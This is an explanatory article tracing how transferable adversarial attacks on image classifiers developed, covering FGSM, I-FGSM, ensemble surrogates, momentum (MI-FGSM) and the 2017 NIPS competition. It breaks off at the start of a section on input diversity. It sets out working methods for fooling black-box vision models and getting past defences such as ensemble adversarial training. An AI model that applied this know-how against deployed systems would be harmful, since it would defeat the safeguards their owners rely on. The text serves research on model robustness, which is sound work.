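# How transferable adversarial attacks developed: gradient updates, random image transformations and intermediate features

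## What a transfer attack is, and why stronger attacks transferred worse

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The altered image looks the same, or nearly the same, to a person. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute such a change directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker does not have the parameters, so they compute the change on a different model, called the surrogate model, and give the altered image to the target model, hoping that it also misclassifies the image. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2013, mostly on image classifiers, because they show how vulnerable a system remains when its owner keeps the parameters secret.

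The usual history of the field has three steps. Designers first changed how an attack uses the surrogate model's gradients, then transformed the image at random before taking the gradient, then targeted the values a network computes in its middle layers. All of this work grew out of two short algorithms and the observation that the one that fooled the surrogate more often seemed to fool other models less often.

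### The setting

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, and $J(x,y)$ the model's loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. The input gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker wants an image $x^{adv}$ that the model misclassifies and that differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$ in every pixel value. This perturbation limit is often 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.063 in papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1.

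An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a specific wrong label chosen in advance. The success rate is the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, the share that receive the chosen label. Early authors calculated success rates in several other ways, and one result below depends on which method is used.

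A white-box attacker has full access to the target model, while a black-box attacker cannot see its inner workings. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) split black-box attackers into two kinds. Interactive attackers can send queries to the target and study its answers, while non-interactive attackers get no feedback and must rely on a local model, or surrogate. They noted that their own simulated attackers had an advantage not included in the non-interactive definition, because the surrogate and target were trained on the same images. In much of the early evidence on transfer, attackers have the same advantage.

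### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported both adversarial examples and their transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their attack used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen label. To test transfer, they split the 60,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST training set into two halves and trained small networks on each. Images that fooled one network every time caused an error rate of 26.2% on a differently shaped network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of about 2.5%.

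That is a weak effect, but when the group enlarged the same perturbations from a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still produced an error rate under 3%. The direction of the perturbation evidently transferred between networks, even those trained on disjoint data. An attack that stops at the first success on its surrogate doesn't go far enough in that direction to fool other networks.

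*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which Biggio and colleagues presented in 2013, already considered an attacker who knows the type of classifier but not the trained model. This attacker trains a surrogate, or stand-in model, if possible on labels that the target has assigned.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into a working attack on commercial services. They queried the target for the labels of 150 digit images and trained a surrogate on them. They then moved each image a small step in the direction that changed the surrogate's output for its label, queried the target for the new images' labels, and retrained the surrogate, repeating this for six rounds. A network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on the surrogate.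 With simpler surrogates (logistic regression), the rates were 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

The surrogate in the MetaMind attack classified only 81.20% of digits correctly. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00% accuracy and still gave 78.72% transfer. So a surrogate can be useful to an attacker without being good at the task. The perturbation was large, though, at 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 76 out of 255. A black-and-white digit remains legible after a change of that size, but the change would be obvious on a photograph. The attack also needs to query the target model. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) judged the number of queries impractical for ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories used in most later work,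 and set out to attack without any.

### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes one gradient and takes one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The sign function replaces every positive number with +1 and every negative number with −1, and leaves zero alone. The attack can ignore the sizes of the gradient's entries because the perturbation limit lets each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, a change $\eta$ would raise it by the sum of gradient times change over all of them. The best choice would then be to change every value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With $n$ pixel values and an average gradient size of $m$, the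 loss would rise by $\epsilon m n$. Because a photograph has a great many pixel values, tiny changes to each add up to a large change in the loss.

The iterative form, I-FGSM, repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and takes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\,\}$$

Clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, who called this the basic iterative method, used $\alpha = 1$ and, for a limit of 16, twenty steps. Here is the first step on three invented pixels:

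| Original value | Gradient | Sign | After FGSM | After one step of I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.020 | +1 | 116 | 101 |
| 37 | −0.300 | −1 | 21 | 36 |
| 250 | +0.001 | +1 | 255 | 251 |

FGSM would raise the third pixel to 266, but clipping limits it to 255, the maximum pixel value. FGSM stops after this one step, while I-FGSM continues. If the first pixel's gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 116 after sixteen steps. The seventeenth step raises it to 117, and clipping returns it to 116. If the second pixel's gradient changes sign after ten steps, the pixel falls to 27 and then climbs back to its original value of 37, whereas FGSM left it at 21. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

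Projected gradient descent (PGD) differs from I-FGSM mainly in where it starts, and many later papers use the two names interchangeably. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from random points within the perturbation limit and found that repeated runs often ended at solutions of similar quality.

### The puzzle

I-FGSM is the stronger attack on the surrogate, as expected, because twenty gradients contain more information about a model than one. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether this advantage transfers to other models. They used four ImageNet classifiers: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third copy with another activation function, and Inception v4. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on each classifier, at a limit of 16, and tested them on the others. They also ran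 an iterative attack that pushes the image towards the label with the lowest predicted probability.

They counted in two ways. The filtered rate covers only images that the surrogate had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The unfiltered rate is the target's error on all 1,000. These are the percentages for examples built on the first Inception v3:

| Attack | Error on the surrogate | Second Inception v3, filtered | Second Inception v3, unfiltered | Inception v4, filtered | Inception v4, unfiltered |
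|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65 | 56 | 52 | 47 | 45 |
| I-FGSM | 78 | 46 | 51 | 33 | 42 |
| Iterative, least likely label | 100 | 13 | 32 | 9 | 27 |

In the filtered columns, the stronger attacks transfer worse, a pattern that later became well known. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the more powerful an attack is against its own model, the less well it transfers, and they recommended single-step attacks for black-box use. This was standard knowledge by 2018, when a table in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) listed a high transfer rate for FGSM and a low one for its iterative version.

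If an attacker sent every image without filtering, FGSM and I-FGSM would have transferred about equally well, fooling the second Inception v3 52% and 51% of the time. The gap returns under a stricter count, in which the target errs only if the correct label is missing from its five best guesses. The error rate is then 28% with FGSM and 17% with I-FGSM. For the least-likely-label attack, the trade-off between strength and transfer appears on any count. The target's error rate under this attack was 32%, but Inception v3 gets about 22% of unaltered images wrong anyway, so the attack added only about 10 percentage points. This variant, not plain I-FGSM, fooled its own model more than 99% of the time in these experiments.

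Dong and colleagues later measured a clearer contrast. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, their FGSM fooled it in 72.3% of cases and their I-FGSM in 100%. Against Inception v4, the same examples succeeded in 28.2% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. FGSM transferred better in ten of their twelve pairings of different, undefended networks. I-FGSM did better by three to five percentage points in the other two, both of which had Inception v3 as the target. The tendency for stronger attacks to transfer worse is therefore moderate.

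The accepted explanation is that stronger attacks overfit to the surrogate. FGSM takes one full-size step using the gradient at the original image, although that gradient describes the loss accurately only near the image. It may therefore miss perturbations that would fool even the surrogate, and Dong and colleagues said that its examples "underfit" the model. I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at every step, so it follows the surrogate's loss more closely. Some of the loss's shape comes from the task and is shared with other networks, but some is specific to the surrogate's weights, and a perturbation that depends on that part has no effect on other networks.

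This is plausible, but in 2016 Kurakin and colleagues offered it in one sentence as a possible explanation and said they had not studied it further. A result from Tramèr and colleagues is consistent with it but does not settle it. They added a small random step before a one-step attack on Inception v3, the surrogate, which raised the error on that model from 69.6% to 80.0% but lowered the error on Inception v4 from 39.2% to 37.2%. However, half of the permitted change in that attack is random, which alone might explain the loss of transfer.

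### Several surrogates at once

Building an attack on several models is an obvious remedy if it transfers poorly because it exploits the quirks of one. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), using five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 images that all five classified correctly and, for each image, chose by hand a target label far in meaning from the true one.

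Untargeted transfer was already common with a single surrogate. Between 61% and 95% of the examples from the iterative optimiser fooled the second network, depending on the pair of networks, and a one-step attack with perturbations of similar size did about as well or somewhat better. Targeted transfer was rare. The surrogate assigned the chosen label to every example, but no other network did so for more than 4% of them.

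Their ensemble attack averages the probabilities that $k$ surrogates assign to the target label $y^*$ and minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(y^*\mid x^{adv})\Big) + \lambda\, d(x,x^{adv})$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and $d$ measures the distance from the original image. In practice they used equal weights, set $\lambda$ to zero and ran 100 steps. Each network in turn served as the target while the other four served as surrogates. The held-out network now gave the chosen label to 46% of the images when it was ResNet-50, 43% for ResNet-101, 38% for ResNet-152, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. In the untargeted version, at least 94% fooled the held-out network.

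Liu and colleagues set no limit on the change to each pixel. They reported the root-mean-square change instead, which was about 23 for the single-surrogate attacks, about 30 for the targeted ensemble and about 17 for the untargeted one. Later papers limited the change to 16 per pixel, which also keeps the root-mean-square change at or below 16, so these images would not have qualified. Part of the gain in targeted transfer may come from the larger distortion, although Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they increased the distortion with one surrogate. The untargeted ensemble transferred better than the single-surrogate attacks with less distortion, so its gain clearly came from the extra surrogates.

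They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classifier with its own set of labels. They judged subjectively that Clarifai gave a label close to the intended one to 18% of the targeted examples built on the ensemble, compared with 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues helps explain why targeted transfer is so much harder. They plotted the labels that each of five networks assigns on a plane through one image, spanned by a gradient direction and a random one. The borders of the correct label's region lay close together across all five networks, so a step that leaves the region in one network tends to leave it in the others. Beyond the border, the networks disagreed on which wrong label to assign. No plane contained more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a single straight step will usually miss the label the attacker wants.

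The same study cast doubt on the first theory of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks behave almost linearly and learn similar weights from similar data, so one perturbation aligns with the weights of all of them. They had some support on MNIST, where a deep network and a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time when both erred on an adversarial digit. But on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the linearity assumption directly and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The ImageNet result doesn't fully refute Goodfellow's argument, which needs only a slight positive alignment between gradients, but shared decision boundaries fit that result better than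 shared gradients do.

### The defence that later attacks had to beat

Kurakin and colleagues mainly studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples along with ordinary images, and transfer was a side question. When they replaced half of each training batch with one-step examples, Inception v3's accuracy on such examples rose from about 30% to 74%. The trained model's accuracy against the iterative least-likely-label attack was only 1.5%, and they found no benefit from training on iterative examples. (*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported the first PGD training at ImageNet scale, which used 53 parallel workers.) Kurakin and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that iterative attacks transferred badly, because a black-box attacker could then make little use of them.

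Tramèr and colleagues showed that the adversarially trained model was weaker than it looked, even against single-step attacks. It misclassified 26.6% of one-step examples built on itself but 36.3% of those built on an undefended Inception v4, so attackers did better without access to the model. This happened because a model trained on examples from its own gradients can lower its training loss in two ways. It can become resistant, or it can curve its loss surface sharply around each image so that the gradient there is no longer useful for finding an attack, an effect known as gradient masking. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient moves the attack out of the sharply curved region, and this raised the white-box error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

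Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed. For each batch the procedure picks at random either the model in training or one of these fixed networks, builds one-step examples on it and puts them in place of half the batch. The model in training has no influence on the fixed networks' gradients and so cannot spoil them. For the test, the authors built five kinds of attack on networks that had played no part in the training, and recorded the worst result. The error rates, in percent:

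| Model | Unaltered images | One-step attack built on the model itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, adversarial training | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary training | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
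| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial training | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble training with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The worst transferred attack raised the last model's error rate to about seven percentage points above its error rate on unaltered images. That model also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition at the NIPS conference, with 95.3% accuracy against other competitors' attacks, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up.

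Iterative white-box attacks worked about as well on the ensemble-trained models as on the earlier one, and Madry and colleagues dismissed the method as a white-box defence. For black-box attacks, Tramèr and colleagues proved a bound on the error under future attacks, but only for attacks not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. In their tests, the strongest transferred attacks were the FGSM ones, because the iterative attacks transferred so poorly. The defence therefore owed part of its success to this poor transfer, and an iterative attack that stayed strong when transferred to another model would be a new threat.

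Dong and colleagues, whose momentum method won both attack tracks of the same competition, tested attacks on three ensemble-trained networks. Plain I-FGSM examples built on Inception v3 fooled these networks 4.1% to 7.5% of the time, and FGSM examples fooled them 4.8% to 11.3% of the time.

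## Momentum in the gradient update: MI-FGSM, 2017

Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), which takes small steps like I-FGSM but bases the direction of each step on a running total of all the gradients so far instead of the newest gradient alone. They took the idea from numerical optimisation, where momentum has been used since the 1960s to speed up and stabilise gradient descent.

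### The algorithm

The attack starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, with an empty total, $g_0 = 0$, and repeats two lines:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t,y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The fraction is the new gradient divided by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. I-FGSM doesn't need this division because it uses only the sign of each entry. The division matters for a running total because, as Dong and colleagues noticed, gradients differ widely in scale from one iteration to the next. One reason is that the gradient of the usual classification loss contains the model's prediction error as a factor. This error is tiny while the surrogate is confident of the correct label and grows once the image starts to fool it, so without the division the late gradients would far outweigh the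 early ones.

The attack multiplies the old total by the decay factor $\mu$ before adding the new gradient. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives I-FGSM, while $\mu = 1$ makes the total a plain sum. The second line moves every pixel value up or down by $\alpha$. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ iterations, so the steps cannot add up to more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 16$ and ten iterations, each step is 1.6. Each iteration still needs only one gradient, so momentum adds almost no computation.

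Take an image of two pixels, $\mu = 1$, and three gradients that already have an L1 norm of 1:

| Iteration | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM moves the pixels | Running total | MI-FGSM moves the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | up, down | (1.3, 0.1) | up, up |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (1.9, 0.5) | up, up |

I-FGSM moves the second pixel up, down and up again, for a net change of 1.6. With momentum, the total for that pixel stays just above zero at the second iteration, so the pixel rises three times and ends 4.8 higher. In a real attack, the two images would differ after the second step, and so would their third gradients. With a decay factor of 0.5, the total at the second iteration would have been 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the pixel would have gone down as in I-FGSM.

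### What momentum did to transfer

For the main experiment, Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They used a perturbation limit of 16, ten iterations and $\mu = 1$. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target, MI-FGSM succeeded 48.8% of the time, against 28.2% for FGSM and 22.8% for I-FGSM. MI-FGSM still fooled the surrogate almost every time, and in most pairings of surrogate and target it more than doubled the success rate of I-FGSM.

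Later groups who ran the same pairing got different rates but a similar ratio. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports 14.8% for I-FGSM and 36.6% for MI-FGSM, with a limit of 15, a step size of 1 and 5,000 images. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports 27.5% and 54.3%, with settings close to the original ones. A success rate for MI-FGSM therefore means little without its set-up, and it is unsafe to compare one paper's new attack with another paper's MI-FGSM figure.

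The success of MI-FGSM depends heavily on the decay factor $\mu$. Dong and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and success on unseen networks rose to a single peak near 1.0 and then fell. The weights of the accumulated gradients may explain this shape. After ten iterations the first gradient has a weight of $\mu^9$. At $\mu = 2$ that is 512, more than the combined weight of the nine later gradients (511). For still larger values, all ten steps follow the sign of the first gradient, which amounts to FGSM split into ten steps. The peak therefore lies between I-FGSM, at $\mu = 0$, and something close to FGSM, at $\mu = 2$. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) repeated the sweep on 10,000 images in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* and found that 1.0 or 1.2 worked best.

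MI-FGSM also maintained its success rate on unseen networks as Dong and colleagues increased the number of iterations from one to ten, while I-FGSM's gradually fell. A first draft of their paper reports a longer run, with examples built on eight networks at once. Between four and twenty iterations, the error caused by I-FGSM fell from 59.5% to 42.8% on VGG-16 and from 63.9% to 46.2% on a DenseNet. The error caused by MI-FGSM rose from 74.0% to 77.9% on VGG-16 and from 76.1% to 82.9% on the DenseNet. Single-step FGSM caused 61.6% error on VGG-16 and 56.2% on the DenseNet.

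According to Zhang and colleagues, ten iterations became the default after MI-FGSM used that number, but it is a poor setting for I-FGSM. In their tests with VGG-16 as the surrogate, I-FGSM averaged 36.1% and MI-FGSM 55.6% at the default settings. With the best settings for each, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%. Most of the gap disappeared, presumably because I-FGSM with few iterations behaves much like FGSM.

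Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also found that MI-FGSM had a modest advantage over FGSM when they attacked a newer mix of networks and defences, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Average success on the twelve other models was about 22% for I-FGSM, 29% for FGSM and 33% for MI-FGSM. Against ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, MI-FGSM reached only 14.5%. They still use MI-FGSM as the base for most other kinds of attack.

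Networks with ensemble adversarial training mostly resisted MI-FGSM when the attacker used only one undefended surrogate. Dong and colleagues called the attack "still ineffective" in this setting, with less than 16% success against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2. When Yin and colleagues reran the attack, examples built on Inception v3 fooled the three defended networks 6.5% to 13.9% of the time, which was two to four times the rate of I-FGSM but only a few percentage points above FGSM.

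### Fusing the logits of several models

To get further, Dong and colleagues combined momentum with several surrogates. Liu and colleagues had averaged the probabilities that the surrogates assign. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits instead, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, l_k(x)$$

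Here $l_k$ is the logit vector of surrogate $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The attack treats $l(x)$ as the output of one large network. A third option is to average the surrogates' losses.

Their argument for logits rests on the gradients. Write $e_y$ for the vector with 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ for the predicted probabilities. Fusing logits and fusing losses give, respectively,

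$$\nabla_x J = (p - e_y)\cdot\sum_k w_k \nabla_x l_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_x J = \sum_k w_k\,(p_k - e_y)\cdot\nabla_x l_k$$

On the left, all surrogates share one prediction error, while on the right each surrogate's gradient is multiplied by its own error, which gives the most weight to the surrogates that the image already fools. Suppose one surrogate gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.1. Their errors are 0.001 and 0.9, so the second surrogate gets 900 times the weight even though the image already fools it. Fusing probabilities reduces this ratio to about 90, and fusing logits removes the imbalance.

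Dong and colleagues tested the three options by holding out each of four undefended networks in turn and attacking the other three together. These are the success rates on the held-out network, in percent:

| Held-out network | FGSM, logits | I-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7 | 72.1 | 87.9 | 83.3 | 81.9 |
| Inception v4 | 39.9 | 61.0 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 |
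| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8 | 54.4 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9 | 43.5 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

The order of the last three columns matches the argument, but the differences are small compared with the effect of momentum. In the first draft, with three iterations of I-FGSM on eight surrogates, fusing losses did slightly better than fusing logits against VGG-16 (62.4% to 61.2%) but slightly worse against the DenseNet. Zhang and colleagues later again ranked fusing logits first.

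I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in every row of the table, whereas with one surrogate it usually transfers worse. This fits the overfitting account, but in the draft's experiment with eight surrogates, I-FGSM did worse than FGSM against VGG-16 at every number of iterations tested. Three of the four networks in the table belong to the Inception family, and VGG-16 is an older design unlike any of the surrogates.

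To test defended targets, Dong and colleagues attacked six networks at once for twenty iterations, then tried the resulting images on a held-out ensemble-trained network. MI-FGSM fooled the two Inception v3 versions 37.6% and 40.3% of the time and the Inception-ResNet v2 version 23.3% of the time, compared with 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% for I-FGSM. These results undermined the best black-box defence then available for ImageNet. However, the six surrogates always included the other two ensemble-trained networks, which made the attack easier because they are closely related to the target.

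Targeted attacks remained weak. Even with six surrogate models and a perturbation limit of 48, three times the usual one, undefended held-out networks assigned the target label to 11.4% to 17.6% of the MI-FGSM examples, and defended networks assigned it to less than 1%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who invent an attack usually choose the models they test it on, but entrants in a 2017 competition could not. Researchers at Google Brain organised the competition, which was held at the NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes its rules and results. Teams submitted programs in three tracks, and the final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

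The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs that fit ImageNet's categories and kept them secret until the end. They fed them to each program in batches of 100, with 500 seconds for a batch, and drew the perturbation limit for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. Then they ran every defence on the output of every attack. An untargeted attack $a$ scored

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\,\big]$$

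where $D$ is the set of defences, $N$ the number of images, and the bracket counts 1 if defence $d$ gives image $I_k$ a wrong label. An attack received no feedback from the defences while it worked. Fooling one of them perfectly earned less than 1% of the available points, so the only way to a high score was an image that fooled many unknown models at once. The time limit came to five seconds per image, which ruled out very long optimisation.

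MI-FGSM won both attack tracks. The untargeted entry fused the logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained, and ran ten iterations with $\mu = 1$. It caused 410,363 errors in 525,000 trials, a score of 78.2%, while the organisers' FGSM baseline scored 34.6%.

The winner beat other serious entries by a small margin. Sangxia Huang came second with 77.7%, using iterative sign steps without momentum on seven networks. Huang averaged gradients over random geometric distortions of the image, an early form of the input transformations that histories usually place after momentum. The team in fourth place, with 76.9%, trained a separate network to produce the perturbations. The winner's method and these two were quite different but finished within 1.3 points of one another, and all three used seven or eight surrogates, including adversarially trained ones. The result is good evidence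 for using many surrogates but weaker evidence for momentum, because no entry ran the winning program without it.

The scoring also rewarded breadth over reliability. The winning attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time against the defence that resisted it best, while Huang's lowest rate was 34.1%. Ranking attacks by their worst result would therefore have put Huang's attack ahead of the winner.

The attackers also knew a good deal about the defences without querying them. The winning attack used the public ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 as a surrogate, and the second-place defence was the same network with random resizing and padding applied to its input. The unmodified network, entered as a baseline, ranked 56th, with 77.3% accuracy on average and 1.9% against the most effective attack on it. The team behind the winning attack also won the defence track, by training a second network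 to remove perturbations before classification.

The team's winning entry in the targeted track relied little on transfer. Their targeted attacks had not transferred at all in tests, so they aimed at a few networks that they expected defenders to use. They also replaced the sign in the update with a rounded value between −2 and 2, which lets pixels change by different amounts. The entry scored 40.2%, twice the organisers' baseline. Every targeted attack in the competition failed completely against at least one defence.

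### Building an example as training a model

Dong and colleagues ended their paper with a comparison that proved as influential as the attack. They argued that building an adversarial example is like training a model, and that transfer is like generalisation, a model's ability to do well on data it has not seen. Yin and colleagues later matched the adversarial example's pixels to the model's parameters, the surrogates to the training data, and the targets to the test data. Running I-FGSM on one surrogate is then like training a model on a single data point, so one would expect overfitting.

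By this comparison, any technique that helps models generalise might also help attacks transfer. Attacking an ensemble of models corresponds to training on more data. Xie and colleagues borrowed data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Yin and colleagues borrowed Adam, an optimiser that also keeps a running average of squared gradients and takes relatively larger steps where gradients have been small. Their attack, built on Inception v3, succeeded against Inception v4 in 60.7% of cases, compared with 54.3% for MI-FGSM.

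That gain may not be due to Adam. Adam divides the accumulated gradient by a positive number, which cannot change its sign, and Yin and colleagues noted that with a sign function their update would have the same direction as MI-FGSM's. So they removed the sign function and scaled the whole step instead. Their attack therefore differs from MI-FGSM in how it spreads the change over the pixels, and they did not report whether the two attacks' perturbations had the same overall size.

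Recent papers continue to borrow from optimisers. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds an adaptive matrix, which optimisers use to scale the step separately for each parameter. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) attributes MI-FGSM's failure to converge to the sign function, which keeps every step at full size however small the gradient becomes. It replaces the sign with a scaling factor that can shrink over the run but never grow, and proves that the resulting attack converges.

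Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, put the comparison on a mathematical footing. Let $L_P(x)$ be the average loss of image $x$ over all the models that training might produce, and $L_E(x)$ its average loss over the $N$ surrogates. Let $x^*$ be the permitted image with the highest $L_P$. They define the transferability error of an adversarial example as its shortfall from this ideal and show that

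$$L_P(x^*) - L_P(x^{adv}) \;\le\; 2\,\sup_x \big|L_P(x) - L_E(x)\big|$$

Because $x^{adv}$ has the highest surrogate loss, $x^*$ can beat it only to the extent that the surrogate loss is wrong on the two images, and each error is at most the supremum. A further theorem bounds that gap, and the bound is tighter when the surrogates are more numerous, simpler and less dependent on one another. Standard theory assumes independent data points, but surrogates trained for the same task are not independent, so the bound includes a penalty for their dependence. In experiments on small image datasets, adding surrogates, up to eighteen, raised the success rate on a separately trained ResNet-18.

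This supports only the half of the comparison about ensembles. The inequality assumes that the attack has found the highest surrogate loss, whichever optimiser it used, so it gives no reason to expect that momentum helps transfer. To argue that it does, Dong and colleagues relied on the view that momentum usually improves a model's generalisation. Yet their first draft introduced momentum as a way to accelerate gradient descent, and I-FGSM did not need to be faster, since it already fooled its surrogate almost every time.

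### Better maxima or larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues offered two explanations of why momentum works. The main one builds on Liu and colleagues' finding that different networks have similar decision boundaries. The boundaries are not identical, and near an image one network may have small pockets of wrong labels that others lack. Such a pocket in the surrogate is a poor local maximum of its loss, where I-FGSM easily gets stuck. An attack with momentum keeps moving in its earlier direction and may pass through.

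As evidence, "Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" reports the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM throughout the attack. This confirms that momentum steadies the direction, but the result was almost inevitable because each running total contains the previous one. The measurement doesn't show that the attack escaped poor local maxima.

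The second explanation, which the paper gives in a single sentence, is that steadier steps cancel out less, so the perturbation as a whole becomes larger, and that alone might help it transfer. In the two-pixel example, the largest change to any pixel is 4.8 for both attacks, so they look equally strong under the usual limit. But the root-mean-square change is 3.6 for I-FGSM and 4.8 for MI-FGSM.

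Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. With pixel changes limited to 16, PGD typically produced a root-mean-square change of about 7, and its momentum version about 12. They compared seven attacks, most built on different optimisers, using four surrogates and nine targets. When they stopped every attack at the same surrogate loss, momentum transferred no better than plain gradient descent and ranked slightly below it. Nearly all the attacks transferred about equally well when stopped instead at a root-mean-square change of 15. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial vision services, also found that a larger overall change improved transfer when the largest pixel change was held fixed.

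These results are strong evidence for the size explanation, with two reservations. First, the update rule Chen and colleagues state adds the gradient itself rather than its sign, so their momentum attack is not quite MI-FGSM. Second, a root-mean-square change of 15 under a limit of 16 means that almost every pixel is near its limit, whereas both attacks normally stop at a much smaller change.

Perturbation size also fails to explain why MI-FGSM transferred far more often than FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4 in the original results. FGSM pushes nearly every pixel to the limit, so its overall change is already about as large as allowed. In an appendix, Dong and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by limiting the root-mean-square change itself to 16 and dropping the sign function. On the same pair of networks, the one-step attack, which uses the full 16, succeeded in 41.0% of cases,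 while the momentum attack succeeded in 67.6% under the same limit. The iterative attack without momentum succeeded in 39.9%, probably with a smaller change, since its steps partly cancel. Larger perturbations may therefore account for much of momentum's gain over I-FGSM, but its gain over FGSM must come from the direction of the perturbation.

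## Random resizing and padding: DI-FGSM, 2018

In 2018, Xie and colleagues introduced the diverse inputs iterative fast gradient sign method (DI-FGSM). It changes the image on which the surrogate computes the gradient and, unlike MI-FGSM, leaves the update rule unchanged. Before some of the steps, it enlarges the image slightly and surrounds it with a random border of zeros. Largely the same group had used this transformation a year earlier to protect networks from attack.

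### The defence it came from

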